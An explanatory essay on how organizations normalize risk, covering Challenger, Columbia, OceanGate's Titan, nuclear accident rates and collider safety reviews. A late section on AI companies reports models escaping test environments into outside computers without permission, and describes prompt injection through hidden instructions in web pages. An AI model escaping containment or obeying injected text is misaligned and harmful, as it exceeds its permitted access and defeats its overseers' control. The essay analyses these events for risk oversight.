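Feynman contrasted the engineers' estimate of the risk, 1 in 100, with management's, 1 in 100,000. In his lecture, he traced one version of this contrast to a dispute over whether the shuttle should carry explosive charges, so that controllers could destroy it if it was about to fall on a city. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, put the danger at about 1 in 100 and wanted the charges. Senior NASA officials put it at 1 in 100,000 and thought the charges unnecessary. The contrast did not come from a survey of people who worked on the O-rings.

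Feynman also asked three engineers and a manager at Marshall to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the main engines. The engineers all wrote about 1 in 200. The manager, Judson Lovingood, first wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident, "minus epsilon," and then that epsilon was 1 in 100,000.

This sample is very small, and a manager who gives an absurdly low figure for the overall risk may still take a particular warning seriously. On the evening of January 27, the day before the accident, Lovingood advised his boss that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted in its objection, and that they should alert Aldrich.

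A weakness in NASA's reviews was that they recorded risks as "acceptable" without saying how large they were, so an engineer and a manager whose estimates differed a thousandfold could both sign the same form.

Feynman found that standards had also loosened for the main engines. The Federal Aviation Administration counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA came to count only a blade that had broken completely. He found no such loosening among the people responsible for the shuttle's flight software, who were careful not to change their criteria during reviews. They worked for the same agency under the same launch schedule, so those pressures alone can't explain why NASA came to accept damaged O-rings.

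Feynman's own theory was that NASA had exaggerated what the shuttle could do in order to get money from Congress, and that its leaders then preferred not to hear about difficulties. This resembles the motivated reasoning in the experiments on pay and role. Feynman admitted that many people had told him why the theory was wrong, and joked that he couldn't remember their reasons.

### Mistake, pressure or power

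The Presidential Commission described managers who waived constraints and accepted a growing risk because they had got away with it before. In a later article, Vaughan summed up her own conclusion as "mistake, not misconduct." She told the magazine Astronomy that the managers were as surprised as everyone else, because they had thought it was safe to fly.

Her view fits the years before the last night well. The reviews were open, and engineers took part in them. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flights at normal temperatures, because tests showed that the backup O-ring would work during the first 170 milliseconds after ignition. McDonald, who opposed the launch, had signed the December letter asking NASA to close the O-ring problem. It is hard to see why the managers' eventual critics went along with so much if the managers were knowingly taking a reckless gamble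 throughout 1985.

Boisjoly and McDonald put more weight on what managers did that night. Boisjoly said he felt that management was "under a lot of pressure to launch," and the Commission concluded that Thiokol had reversed itself to accommodate a major customer. Mason denied that NASA's remarks had made much difference to him. He said the managers had realized only in their private discussion that an O-ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. That was a poor reason to overrule the engineers, because it addressed erosion, and they were mainly worried that cold O-rings would move too slowly.

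The sociologist Charles Perrow, known for arguing that accidents are inevitable in some complex technologies, objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture hides the use of power. Thiokol's engineers and managers had the same charts and had worked together for years, but in the end only the managers could decide. Vaughan's theory explains why NASA found the warning unpersuasive, but Perrow's objection better explains how Thiokol's managers could reverse, in half an hour, a recommendation that their engineers supported.

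Groupthink fits less well as an explanation, because Boisjoly and others disagreed loudly for hours. According to Astronomy, social scientists at first saw Challenger as a case of a close group suppressing disagreement. The silence when NASA asked for objections looks more like groupthink, but by then the managers had already overruled Boisjoly and the others.

A manager under pressure can also sincerely believe that a launch is safe. Lund may have felt pressure from a customer, started looking for reasons to launch, and found them convincing. The testimony doesn't prove that any manager expected the seal to fail, but a manager can still be responsible for a belief he reached too easily.

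### What "normalization of deviance" means

Vaughan used "normalization of deviance" to describe how people at NASA came to accept hardware that was not behaving as its designers had intended. They did this by following procedures, and the waivers that outsiders took for rule-breaking were part of those procedures. People now use the phrase differently, for almost any bad habit, such as a pilot skipping a checklist because skipping it has never caused trouble.

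Short summaries often lose this distinction. Columbia Magazine says NASA deviated from "safety protocols," although the same article says NASA consistently followed its decision-making structure. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, applies the term "normalization of deviance" to a culture that minimized or dismissed unwanted test results. Some people at NASA did that, but the more unsettling part of Vaughan's account is that engineers often studied the results at length before accepting them.

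She probably overstates how completely NASA obeyed its own rules, since Marshall failed to report the launch constraint. But even perfect reporting would not have restored the original standard. An auditor in 1985 who checked only whether officials had held the reviews and signed the waivers would have found little wrong. To see the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the original design, in which hot gas never touched the rubber, with the latest review, in which officials accepted that it would.

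## Telling accepted danger from real learning in an organization's record

An auditor who finds that an organization has loosened its original standard still doesn't know whether anything has gone wrong. Engineers often set the first limits by guesswork, before anyone has operated the technology. Suppose a pump at a chemical plant vibrates more than its manual allows. If the engineers discover that the manual's author copied the limit from a smaller pump, and that this one can vibrate twice as much without wearing out, they should raise the limit. Treating every departure from an early guess as an emergency would leave them less time for real dangers and teach the staff to ignore alarms.

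In the written record, this looks much like NASA's acceptance of O-ring erosion, because in both cases engineers studied an anomaly, wrote a justification and changed the rule. To tell them apart, a board can ask whether the engineers understood the cause, whether they set the new limit beforehand, who had to prove what, and how much of the justification rested on past success.

### Questions to ask about a changed standard

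Engineers who understand the cause of an anomaly can predict when it will happen again and how bad it will be. When NASA strengthened its leak test to protect the nozzle O-rings, damage to them became more common. A fix that makes damage more frequent has at best replaced one problem with another. A board should ask what results the engineers expected from a fix and compare them with the actual results.

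A limit is most useful if engineers choose it before they see the next result. NASA partly did this, since Thiokol had calculated a maximum erosion of 0.090 inches a year before a nozzle O-ring lost nearly twice as much. But nobody had committed to act if erosion exceeded that maximum, so Mulloy could explain why it didn't apply. A good limit therefore includes a planned response, such as "if erosion exceeds 0.090 inches, we stop flying until an outside team has explained it." *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats the choice of warning threshold as an optimization problem. A low threshold produces false alarms, and a high one leaves little time to react.

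The limit should also be in writing, because people misremember what they expected. In an experiment that Dolan (2019) describes in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, 62 pilots predicted how three planned flights would turn out. Ten days later, the researchers told them the outcomes and asked them to recall their predictions. When a flight had ended safely or in a crash, the pilots tended to remember giving that outcome a higher probability than they had.

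The burden of proof has shifted if people who want to stop must show that the technology will fail, as Thiokol's engineers had to the night before Challenger's launch. It can also shift less visibly, through paperwork. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and required a written reason for flying with each one. After the accident, a National Academies committee audited NASA's reviews of these parts. It concluded that NASA used the written reasons to justify accepting designs "as is," and found little emphasis on creative ways to eliminate the possible failures.

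A reader can check how much a justification depends on past success by crossing out every statement that nothing has gone wrong so far. In the pump example, the wear tests remain. If almost nothing remains, the organization has learned little except that no failure has happened yet.

The board should ask all these questions about the total change since the original design, because each step may look reasonable alone. Barkett and colleagues give the example of MCAS, the flight-control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It began as a minor system that would push the nose down only in rare conditions. Boeing expanded its authority during development and made it rely on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable.

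An honest organization can still fail some of these tests. Engineers working on a new technology often don't know the cause of an anomaly yet, and they may have good reasons to continue. They should then record the anomaly as unexplained and limit what they do until they know more. The warning sign is an anomaly marked "resolved" when nobody can explain it.

### How much a run of successes proves

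NASA's managers had 24 safe flights behind them when they launched Challenger. If each flight has the same probability of disaster, p, and the flights are independent, the chance of n safe flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 11.7%

After 24 safe flights, the record alone couldn't rule out a failure rate of nearly one in eight. Dividing 3 by the number of successes gives a quick approximation of this limit, here 12.5%.

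The record was also nearly useless for settling the dispute between the engineers, who put the risk per flight at about 1 in 100, and the managers, who said 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 safe flights was 99.98% by the managers' figure and 78.6% by the engineers', so the record favored the managers by a factor of only about 1.3. Someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely should have ended up giving the managers' figure a 56% chance.

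NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights for the record to favor the managers' estimate by 20 to 1, which would have taken about 33 years at its 1985 rate of nine flights a year. Lowering the upper bound on the risk to 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights without a loss.

These calculations make the record look better than it is, because they assume that the next flight will resemble earlier ones. Challenger's last launch, for example, was much colder than any before it. An organization with few relevant successes needs other evidence, and *An improved approach for flight readiness assessment* describes one way to combine such evidence. Engineers first use the physics of a particular failure to calculate a range of probabilities for it, then update that range with Bayesian statistics as tests and flights accumulate.

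### What the damaged flights could have shown

The damaged O-rings contained more information than the safe landings did. *Challenger*, Cherry's handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo, reprints the introduction to a 1989 article by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley. They asked what would have counted as proof that the launch was unsafe. They argued that any answer has to be a probability because O-ring damage is partly random.

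Dalal and his colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of damage change linearly with temperature, to data from 23 earlier launches. They found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They estimated that the probability of catastrophic field-joint failure was at least 13% at the launch temperature of 31°F, and that waiting until 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

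The 13% is an extrapolation to a temperature far below any in the data, so it could be much too high or too low. The statisticians also knew which part had failed. But they didn't pick temperature with hindsight alone, since Thiokol's engineers had raised it the night before the launch. The calculation needed only data that NASA already had, and even a rough answer of 1 in 10 would have been hard to call an acceptable risk.

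On the chart people used that night, the damaged flights formed a U shape, with the most damage at the coldest and warmest temperatures. The warmest flight on the chart had two damaged O-rings. Cherry wonders whether people would have seen the effect of temperature if that flight had had only one.

### Why near misses reassure people

NASA's managers took comfort from flights that had nearly gone wrong, which is a common reaction to near misses. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports an experiment in which students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

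Stephen Walmsley and Andrew Gilbey, who also ran the prediction experiment, found a similar pattern among pilots. They had 142 pilots read about fictional colleagues who took off into doubtful weather without the training to fly on instruments. The decision to take off was the same in every case, but some colleagues landed without incident, some flew into cloud and managed to turn back, and some crashed. According to Dolan, participants judged the colleagues who turned back much like those who had no trouble, but thought those who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk. Most participants flew small aircraft and had limited experience, so airline captains might be less influenced by the outcome.

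Dillon and Tinsley's later experiments in the same paper measured choices rather than ratings. People who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who didn't because the situation felt safer to them, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the statistical probability of failure. A board that asks its engineers only for a probability could therefore miss this shift, so it should also ask what precautions they would now be willing to drop.

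Visible damage seems to prevent this complacency. In a hurricane experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than people who heard nothing, but people who heard about a near miss with obvious harm were not. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic but didn't change their general willingness to take risks. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) also examines how near misses can push people toward more or less risk.

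A near miss ought sometimes to be reassuring, because it shows that a system can survive a problem. But it also shows that the problem happens, and the net effect can be calculated. Suppose engineers expect a certain anomaly on 1 flight in 100 and think that 1 in 10 such anomalies would destroy the vehicle. They are as confident of the second figure as if they had seen ten anomalies, one of them disastrous. They therefore estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 per flight. Over the next 20 flights, the anomaly appears five times and does no harm.

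The engineers should now think that only 1 anomaly in 15 would be fatal. But the anomaly has appeared on a quarter of recent flights, so if that rate continues, the risk per flight is 1/4 × 1/15, or 1 in 60. After twenty safe flights, the estimated risk is about 17 times what it was before them. A manager who considered only that all five anomalies were harmless would have lowered the estimate.

Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events*, links risky choices after a near miss to base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such events happen. This suggests starting any report on the latest anomaly with how often such anomalies occur.

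Counts of anomalies can mislead too, because somebody has to recognize an anomaly before recording it. Peter Madsen, Dillon and a NASA colleague studied in-flight anomalies on the agency's unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. NASA was more likely to recognize near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and emphasized the project's importance, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014). So when reported near misses fall, a board needs to find out whether the technology has improved or people have stopped reporting.

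### Columbia's foam

On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and punctured the edge of a wing. Foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven earlier launches, BYU News reports, and the shuttle had returned each time.

Seven harmless strikes are weak evidence of safety, because by the same calculation as before, they are compatible with a chance of disaster as high as 35% per strike. The longer record didn't help much either. NASA had flown 87 times without losing a shuttle between Challenger and Columbia's last mission, which is still compatible with a chance of disaster as high as about 3% per flight.

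The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report describes how NASA did badly on all four tests. The original requirements did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the orbiter, whose heat shield wasn't built to withstand impacts. NASA came to treat foam strikes as a maintenance problem because technicians could repair the damage between flights. But nobody fully understood why the foam came off, and even the board couldn't establish exactly why the fatal piece had.

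In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank hit one of the boosters. Managers decided not to classify this as an in-flight anomaly and asked for a study of the cause, but its deadline slipped until after Columbia was due to land. The argument for flying again relied largely on past success: the tank hadn't changed, and foam had never caused serious damage. Linda Ham, who led the management team for Columbia's mission, called this rationale "lousy" in an email while the shuttle was in orbit.

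During the flight, engineers who had seen film of the strike wanted images of the wing taken in orbit, but managers didn't try to get them. The board found that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, although the usual rule was to prove that it was safe. They couldn't do this without the images.

NASA had studied the Challenger accident at length and knew the story of the O-rings, but that didn't help managers recognize the same pattern in the shuttle's heat shield. Some staff had worried about the heat shield for years. In 1988, conversations with astronauts and the head of the mission-safety office prompted the risk analyst who wrote *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* to study the shuttle's heat-shield tiles.

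### OceanGate's Titan

On June 18, 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard, including Stockton Rush, the chief executive of its operator, OceanGate. Rush was piloting it, so he presumably believed his own assurances that it was safe.

Titan's hull was made of carbon fiber, an unusual material for a vessel that has to survive deep-sea pressure. OceanGate relied on sensors in the hull to detect the sound of breaking fibers and measure strain. In July 2022, people aboard heard a loud bang as Titan surfaced from a dive, and afterward the strain readings changed. Rush thought the hull had shifted in its frame. A thorough inspection could have tested this explanation, but OceanGate kept diving that summer.

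US Coast Guard investigators concluded in their August 2025 report that OceanGate should have analyzed the sensor data and acted on it. Instead, the company stored Titan badly and did no preventive maintenance before the 2023 season. The sensors were supposed to give a warning in time to stop, but such a system protects people only if the operator decides in advance which reading will end the dives and gives someone the authority to end them.

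OceanGate had responded better to an earlier anomaly, scrapping Titan's first hull in 2019 after finding a crack. The difference fits Dillon and Tinsley's hurricane experiment, since a crack is visible damage, whereas the 2022 bang showed up as a change in a graph and the submersible still worked. But two decisions by one company aren't enough to establish that this was the reason.

Diane Vaughan's account of people following procedures fits Challenger much better than it fits Titan. The Coast Guard found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, and had avoided regulators' scrutiny. The four tests still work in such a case because they depend on the evidence for a changed standard, not on whether the people who changed it were sincere.

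### Do safe organizations drift too?

Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance*, reviewed 33 studies that applied Vaughan's idea to high-risk industries. The studies covered oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues say the review found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in all these industries. Contributing factors included production pressure, culture and a lack of negative consequences. Sedlar and colleagues call their framework preliminary and suggest future work use primary data.

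The bigger difficulty is that researchers mostly choose cases after a disaster. Sandman, who writes about risk communication, points out in *Interpreting Near Misses* that investigators of a serious accident look for earlier warnings and almost always find some, while nobody catalogs the near misses that led to nothing. Limited access to information narrows the choice further. An article in The Systems Thinker (2012) uses the shuttle disasters as examples because the information is public, and notes that private organizations with the same problems don't publish them.

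Suppose every organization that had a disaster had previously accepted a serious anomaly. If 80% of organizations without a disaster had done so too, finding an accepted anomaly in a company's files would multiply the odds of a future disaster by only 1.25. If the figure were 20%, it would multiply the odds by five. A board can't learn from the 33 studies which figure is closer to the truth.

Studies that include successes as well as failures provide better evidence. One covered more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34% of what they had learned from a success, according to strategy+business. In a summary from Georgetown University, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, who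 studied near misses at airlines, suggest that this is because success leads decision makers to settle into established routines and search less for improvements.

This supports the idea that organizations learn poorly from success, but it doesn't show that accepting anomalies causes disasters. To test that, researchers would have to sample organizations before anyone knew which would have an accident, score how each handled its anomalies, and then track which ones had accidents. An accepted anomaly therefore gives a board a reason to read the engineering evidence closely, but only a modest reason to raise its risk estimate before doing so.

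### Are AI companies drifting or learning?

In September 2026, Barkett and colleagues argued that the conditions behind past disasters are all present at the leading AI companies. Competition puts pressure on schedules, and each release without a catastrophe makes the next one easier to justify. Safety researchers may not reach the people who decide, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies. A company can therefore complete every safety process and still drift toward failure.

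AI companies also lack a mature standard to drift from. NASA's engineers knew that hot gas was never supposed to touch an O-ring. Barkett and colleagues write that when nobody has established how a safe model behaves, industry practice becomes the baseline, and it can be hard to tell a worrying anomaly from normal behavior. This makes it even more important for a company to set its limits beforehand.

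The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower argument that avoids this problem, because software security does have an old standard that a program shouldn't trust input from strangers. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, an essay on his blog Embrace The Red, he writes that language models are unreliable and that attackers can hijack them through prompt injection, by hiding instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Yet companies increasingly let a model's output trigger consequential actions without a person checking it, and "temporary" shortcuts become the new baseline because the systems keep working. Willison (2025), a programmer, recommended the essay that December in a post of the same title. He had long wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused a loss that made headlines.

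A record without incidents is even weaker evidence that a system is safe from attackers than that a rocket is safe to fly. The shuttle calculation assumed that each flight was an independent trial with the same risk. Attackers choose when to strike and may wait until a system controls something worth stealing, so a year without attacks is little evidence of whether one would succeed.

Neither argument proves that the companies are drifting. Barkett and colleagues admit that departures of safety researchers and revisions to safety policies are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that people in AI are much more aware of these risks than NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage, though NASA's experience with Columbia suggests that awareness may not be enough.

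They propose testing this with the companies' published safety policies. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety information and generally qualify or strengthen the policies' thresholds. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive. Nobody has yet done this analysis, and it would be difficult. If rivals released a major model every 30 days, half of all revisions would fall within 15 days after the latest release by chance. A company might also loosen a rule because it had learned that a danger was smaller than it feared, as the engineers did with the pump. Researchers would therefore need to consider the reasons for each revision as well as its date and direction.

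The companies' response to recent failures is evidence against a simple drift into accepting danger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and gotten into outside computers without permission. Both said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards, MPR News reported. By contrast, NASA's managers didn't classify the foam strike of October 2002 as an anomaly, and they kept flying the shuttle.

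The announcements would be stronger evidence if the companies could easily have kept quiet, but that is difficult when the computers belong to someone else. A pause in some evaluations is also much smaller than a pause in development. Evaluations are one way a company finds out what its models can do, so if training continued during the pause, the company might know less about its newest model when evaluations resumed.

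A regulator could apply the four tests to the decision to restart. It would ask each company for its explanation of how the models got out, the conditions for resuming that it set before it knew whether it could meet them, and the name of whoever had to show that they were met. It should also ask about milder cases since then, such as a model breaking out of a test environment without reaching anyone else's computer. The company's records should show whether staff investigated these cases as anomalies or had come to expect them.

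## Checking whether the insiders are right

People can join a company because they think its technology is safe, stay because the pay is good, grow used to its anomalies, and still be right about the risk. Evidence of bias is a reason to rely less on their estimate, but it doesn't reveal the true probability. A board can learn more by comparing insiders' past estimates with what happened later, and by having outsiders check the argument behind the current one. It should also examine the critics closely, because they are self-selected too.

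### What the shuttle's record showed

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If the engineers' estimate of a 1 in 100 chance of loss had been right for every flight, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39%. With the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million. The 24 safe flights before Challenger were slightly more likely under the managers' estimate, but the full record is about 260,000 times more likely under the engineers'.

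The engineers, however, seem to have been too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's final risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate how dangerous earlier launches had been. Its estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12, according to *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014). A newspaper report quoted in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 for the next 16. By either account, the engineers' estimate was too low by a factor of roughly ten and the managers' by a factor of roughly ten thousand.

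Hindsight may exaggerate the early danger. By the newspaper's figures, NASA had only a 7% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, so either the early crews were lucky or the figures are somewhat too high. The model also includes lessons from both accidents. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last launch, the true risk was about five times what a detailed assessment could have found at the time. Even a careful and disinterested analyst would therefore have estimated about 1 in 50.

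The shuttle didn't get steadily safer as NASA gained experience. Hamlin found little improvement over the first 25 flights, because NASA hadn't dealt with the main sources of risk. The redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40%. The risk later rose by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris began to hit the orbiter.

Formal risk studies came closer than the managers did but still underestimated the risk. Immediately after Challenger, a contractor's study for NASA put it at 1 in 78, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Some later studies were more optimistic. *A Prognostic Launch Vehicle Probability of Failure Assessment Methodology for Conceptual Systems*, by Williams, Ross and Nieberding, attributes much of this optimism to methods that count part failures but omit human error.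 A table of component failure rates would not include an error like the one in 1999, when someone typed a zero instead of a one in a Titan rocket's software, the checks missed it, and the rocket stranded a military satellite in a useless orbit.

New rockets have often failed more than their designers' models predicted. Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, explain that the models typically describe a mature vehicle, after testing and early flights have exposed many of its faults. Benjamin and colleagues put the total risk at the start of the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz program at about ten times the risk from known causes. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas rocket and close to one for Delta, because Delta's designers had started from an older rocket and replaced its unreliable parts. An insider's risk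 estimate therefore deserves more suspicion for a really new technology than for a modest change to a proven one.

### Core melts, predicted and counted

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full modern assessment of the risk from American nuclear power plants. It estimated the chance that a reactor's core would melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of operation. Benjamin and colleagues compare this with three accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, which is 1 in 5,000, or four times the predicted rate. If the study's figure had applied everywhere, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%, which counts against the estimate but is not conclusive.

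The causes of the accidents are more informative than their number. Operators at Three Mile Island lacked instruments that would have shown them what was happening, a problem the study had left out. At Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk analysts of the time did not model. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. Counting that accident alone gives one in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's prediction. This doesn't show that the study was accurate, because any forecast looks good if you remove the accidents it failed to foresee. But it does suggest that the analysts estimated the dangers they had thought of fairly well, and that most of the error came from dangers they hadn't considered.

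Other sources count accidents differently. *General Conclusions*, a chapter in a book on nuclear accidents, finds 11 core melts in 14,400 reactor-years, or about one per 1,300 reactor-years, which is 15 times the study's rate. A total that high counts the three melted reactors at Fukushima as three accidents and includes accidents from the early days of nuclear power. The list in *How Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown changed the probability of nuclear accidents*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, includes accidents at gas-cooled reactors in Scotland and France, and accidents that released no radioactive material outside the unit.

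An engineer at an American plant can fairly object that a gas-cooled reactor in Scotland has little in common with hers, and that pooling such different reactors could give the wrong accident rate. The 1975 study also didn't cover Chernobyl's type of reactor, although it did cover two types, those used at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. But if she excludes every reactor that differs from her own, she may have only one accident left, or none, and the true rate could be several times higher or lower than the record suggests.

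The usual statistical methods also assume that accidents are independent. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, argue that they aren't. For example, one tsunami led to three melted cores, and operators elsewhere change their plants after an accident. Using a moving average that gives recent years more weight, they found that Fukushima increased tenfold the estimated risk of a core melt somewhere in the world in the following year. Reactors in other countries did not become ten times more dangerous after the accident. Estimates made this way jump after an accident and fall during quiet years, so the tenfold increase depends partly on how quickly the method discounts the past.

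Estimates of the risk of a major nuclear accident still disagreed in 2016. In *Bayesian and non Bayesian assessments of the risks of nuclear accidents*, Bizet and Lévêque (2016) contrast a rate of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, based on past events, with 1 in a million from safety assessments. With 400 reactors worldwide, the first rate implies a major accident every 25 years on average, and the second, one every 2,500 years.

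Outsiders have a track record too. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima, because air pollution from coal kills people every year without any accident, yet many people fear nuclear power more. Someone who noticed in 1975 that the experts were overconfident and adopted the public's fears instead might have chosen coal and done more harm. The experts underestimated how often cores would melt, but a meltdown doesn't always kill people, and the one at Three Mile Island caused no known deaths. Public fear also isn't an estimate of probability, since people may accept that a reactor accident is unlikely and still fear it more than air pollution.

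### Can outsiders follow the argument?

A track record is little help in judging the risk of a disaster that has never happened and that nobody would survive. In 1999 the public began to worry about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. One fear was that it might make a "strangelet," a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth.

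Physicists wrote the safety reviews. Brookhaven's review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, argued that theory alone ruled out the danger. It added that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

The reviewers showed their reasoning, so other people could criticize it. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) noted that physicists generally found the theoretical arguments convincing, but he criticized how the reviewers had interpreted the evidence from space. With cautious assumptions, the Moon's survival showed only that the chance of destroying the Earth was below about 1 in 10,000. In the first version of Brookhaven's review, the reviewers called this "a comfortable margin of error." After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and relied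 on the theory.

A second group of physicists calculated that the risk over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million. They concluded that it would be safe to run it for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1, so their limit allowed for a good chance that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. Kent also multiplied the limit by the world's population of six billion, which gives 120 expected deaths. The group's leader called this "absurd." Kent thought it clear that nobody would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

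None of this shows that the collider was dangerous. The figure of 2 in 100 million was an upper limit, and Kent says that if current theory is correct, the risk is zero. He found that experts in the physics had made elementary mistakes about risk, and that these mistakes made the machine sound safer. CERN had helped to fund Kent's work, but readers can check his multiplication regardless of who funded it.

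Kent also asked how small such a risk should be. British nuclear waste policy aimed to keep the yearly chance of an event that might kill about five people below one in a million. Scaling this to six billion deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10^15 per year, far below what the evidence from space could establish. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed an experiment, and he wanted experts with no stake in the experiment to help set them.

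In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a subtler flaw. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody could observe that their own planet had been destroyed. They corrected for this survivorship bias, partly with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk was below 1 in 10^12 per year. The collider still looked safe, but Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that by then it had been running for five years with a flawed safety argument.

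CERN's safety review of the Large Hadron Collider had even closer ties to the machine. CERN's management commissioned *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), and four of its five authors worked at CERN. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays had already produced about 100,000 Large Hadron Colliders' worth of collisions on Earth.

There is a gap in that argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might pass straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore gave several reasons for thinking the collider safe:

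1. Any microscopic black hole should evaporate almost at once.
2. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays made, and it has survived them.
3. If black holes were both stable and neutral, dense stars such as white dwarfs and neutron stars would still have stopped them. Any that grew fast enough to threaten the Earth would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can see very old ones.

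If the first reason is wrong, the second probably holds. A black hole would lose its charge through much the same physics that makes it evaporate, so if physicists are wrong about evaporation, black holes would probably stay charged.

The review's summary was less careful. *The Black Hole Case* compares it with the technical paper behind it, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano. Mangano also co-wrote the review. In the technical paper, he and Giddings conceded that they could not guarantee that the Earth would trap black holes from cosmic rays in every scenario. The review left out this caution and said that "the planet still exists." According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of probabilities below 1 in 10^40.

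No human argument can justify a number that small, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is much larger. The earlier calculation of the risk from a failed argument used the raw rate at which journals retract papers. Ord and colleagues think serious flaws are more common than that, based on a statistical model in which journals would retract an estimated 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the best. Using 1 in 1,000 raises the one-in-a-billion risk in that calculation to about one in a million.

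Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Longer calculations have more places to go wrong. One of the strangelet arguments had about 30 steps. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%, which is more than a million times the yearly risk that the argument was meant to establish.

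The weak part of this method is its estimate of the chance of disaster if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what that chance is, and the method's answer is proportional to it. They have a reasonable reply to the complaint that their method would forbid everything, including dropping a pencil. There is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that their own paper may be wrong, but even a 90% chance of that would still raise the one-in-a-billion risk to about one in 10 million.

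Independent arguments reduce the problem. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of failing independently, all three would fail one time in a million. CERN's three reasons are much better than one, though they are not fully independent.

CERN's physicists had as much reason as NASA's managers to want a reassuring answer. But a physicist at a rival laboratory can recalculate how long a white dwarf would survive, and nobody could check the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 that way. Once capable outsiders have checked an argument, the remaining doubt is mostly about errors that everyone missed, which have little to do with the insiders' salaries.

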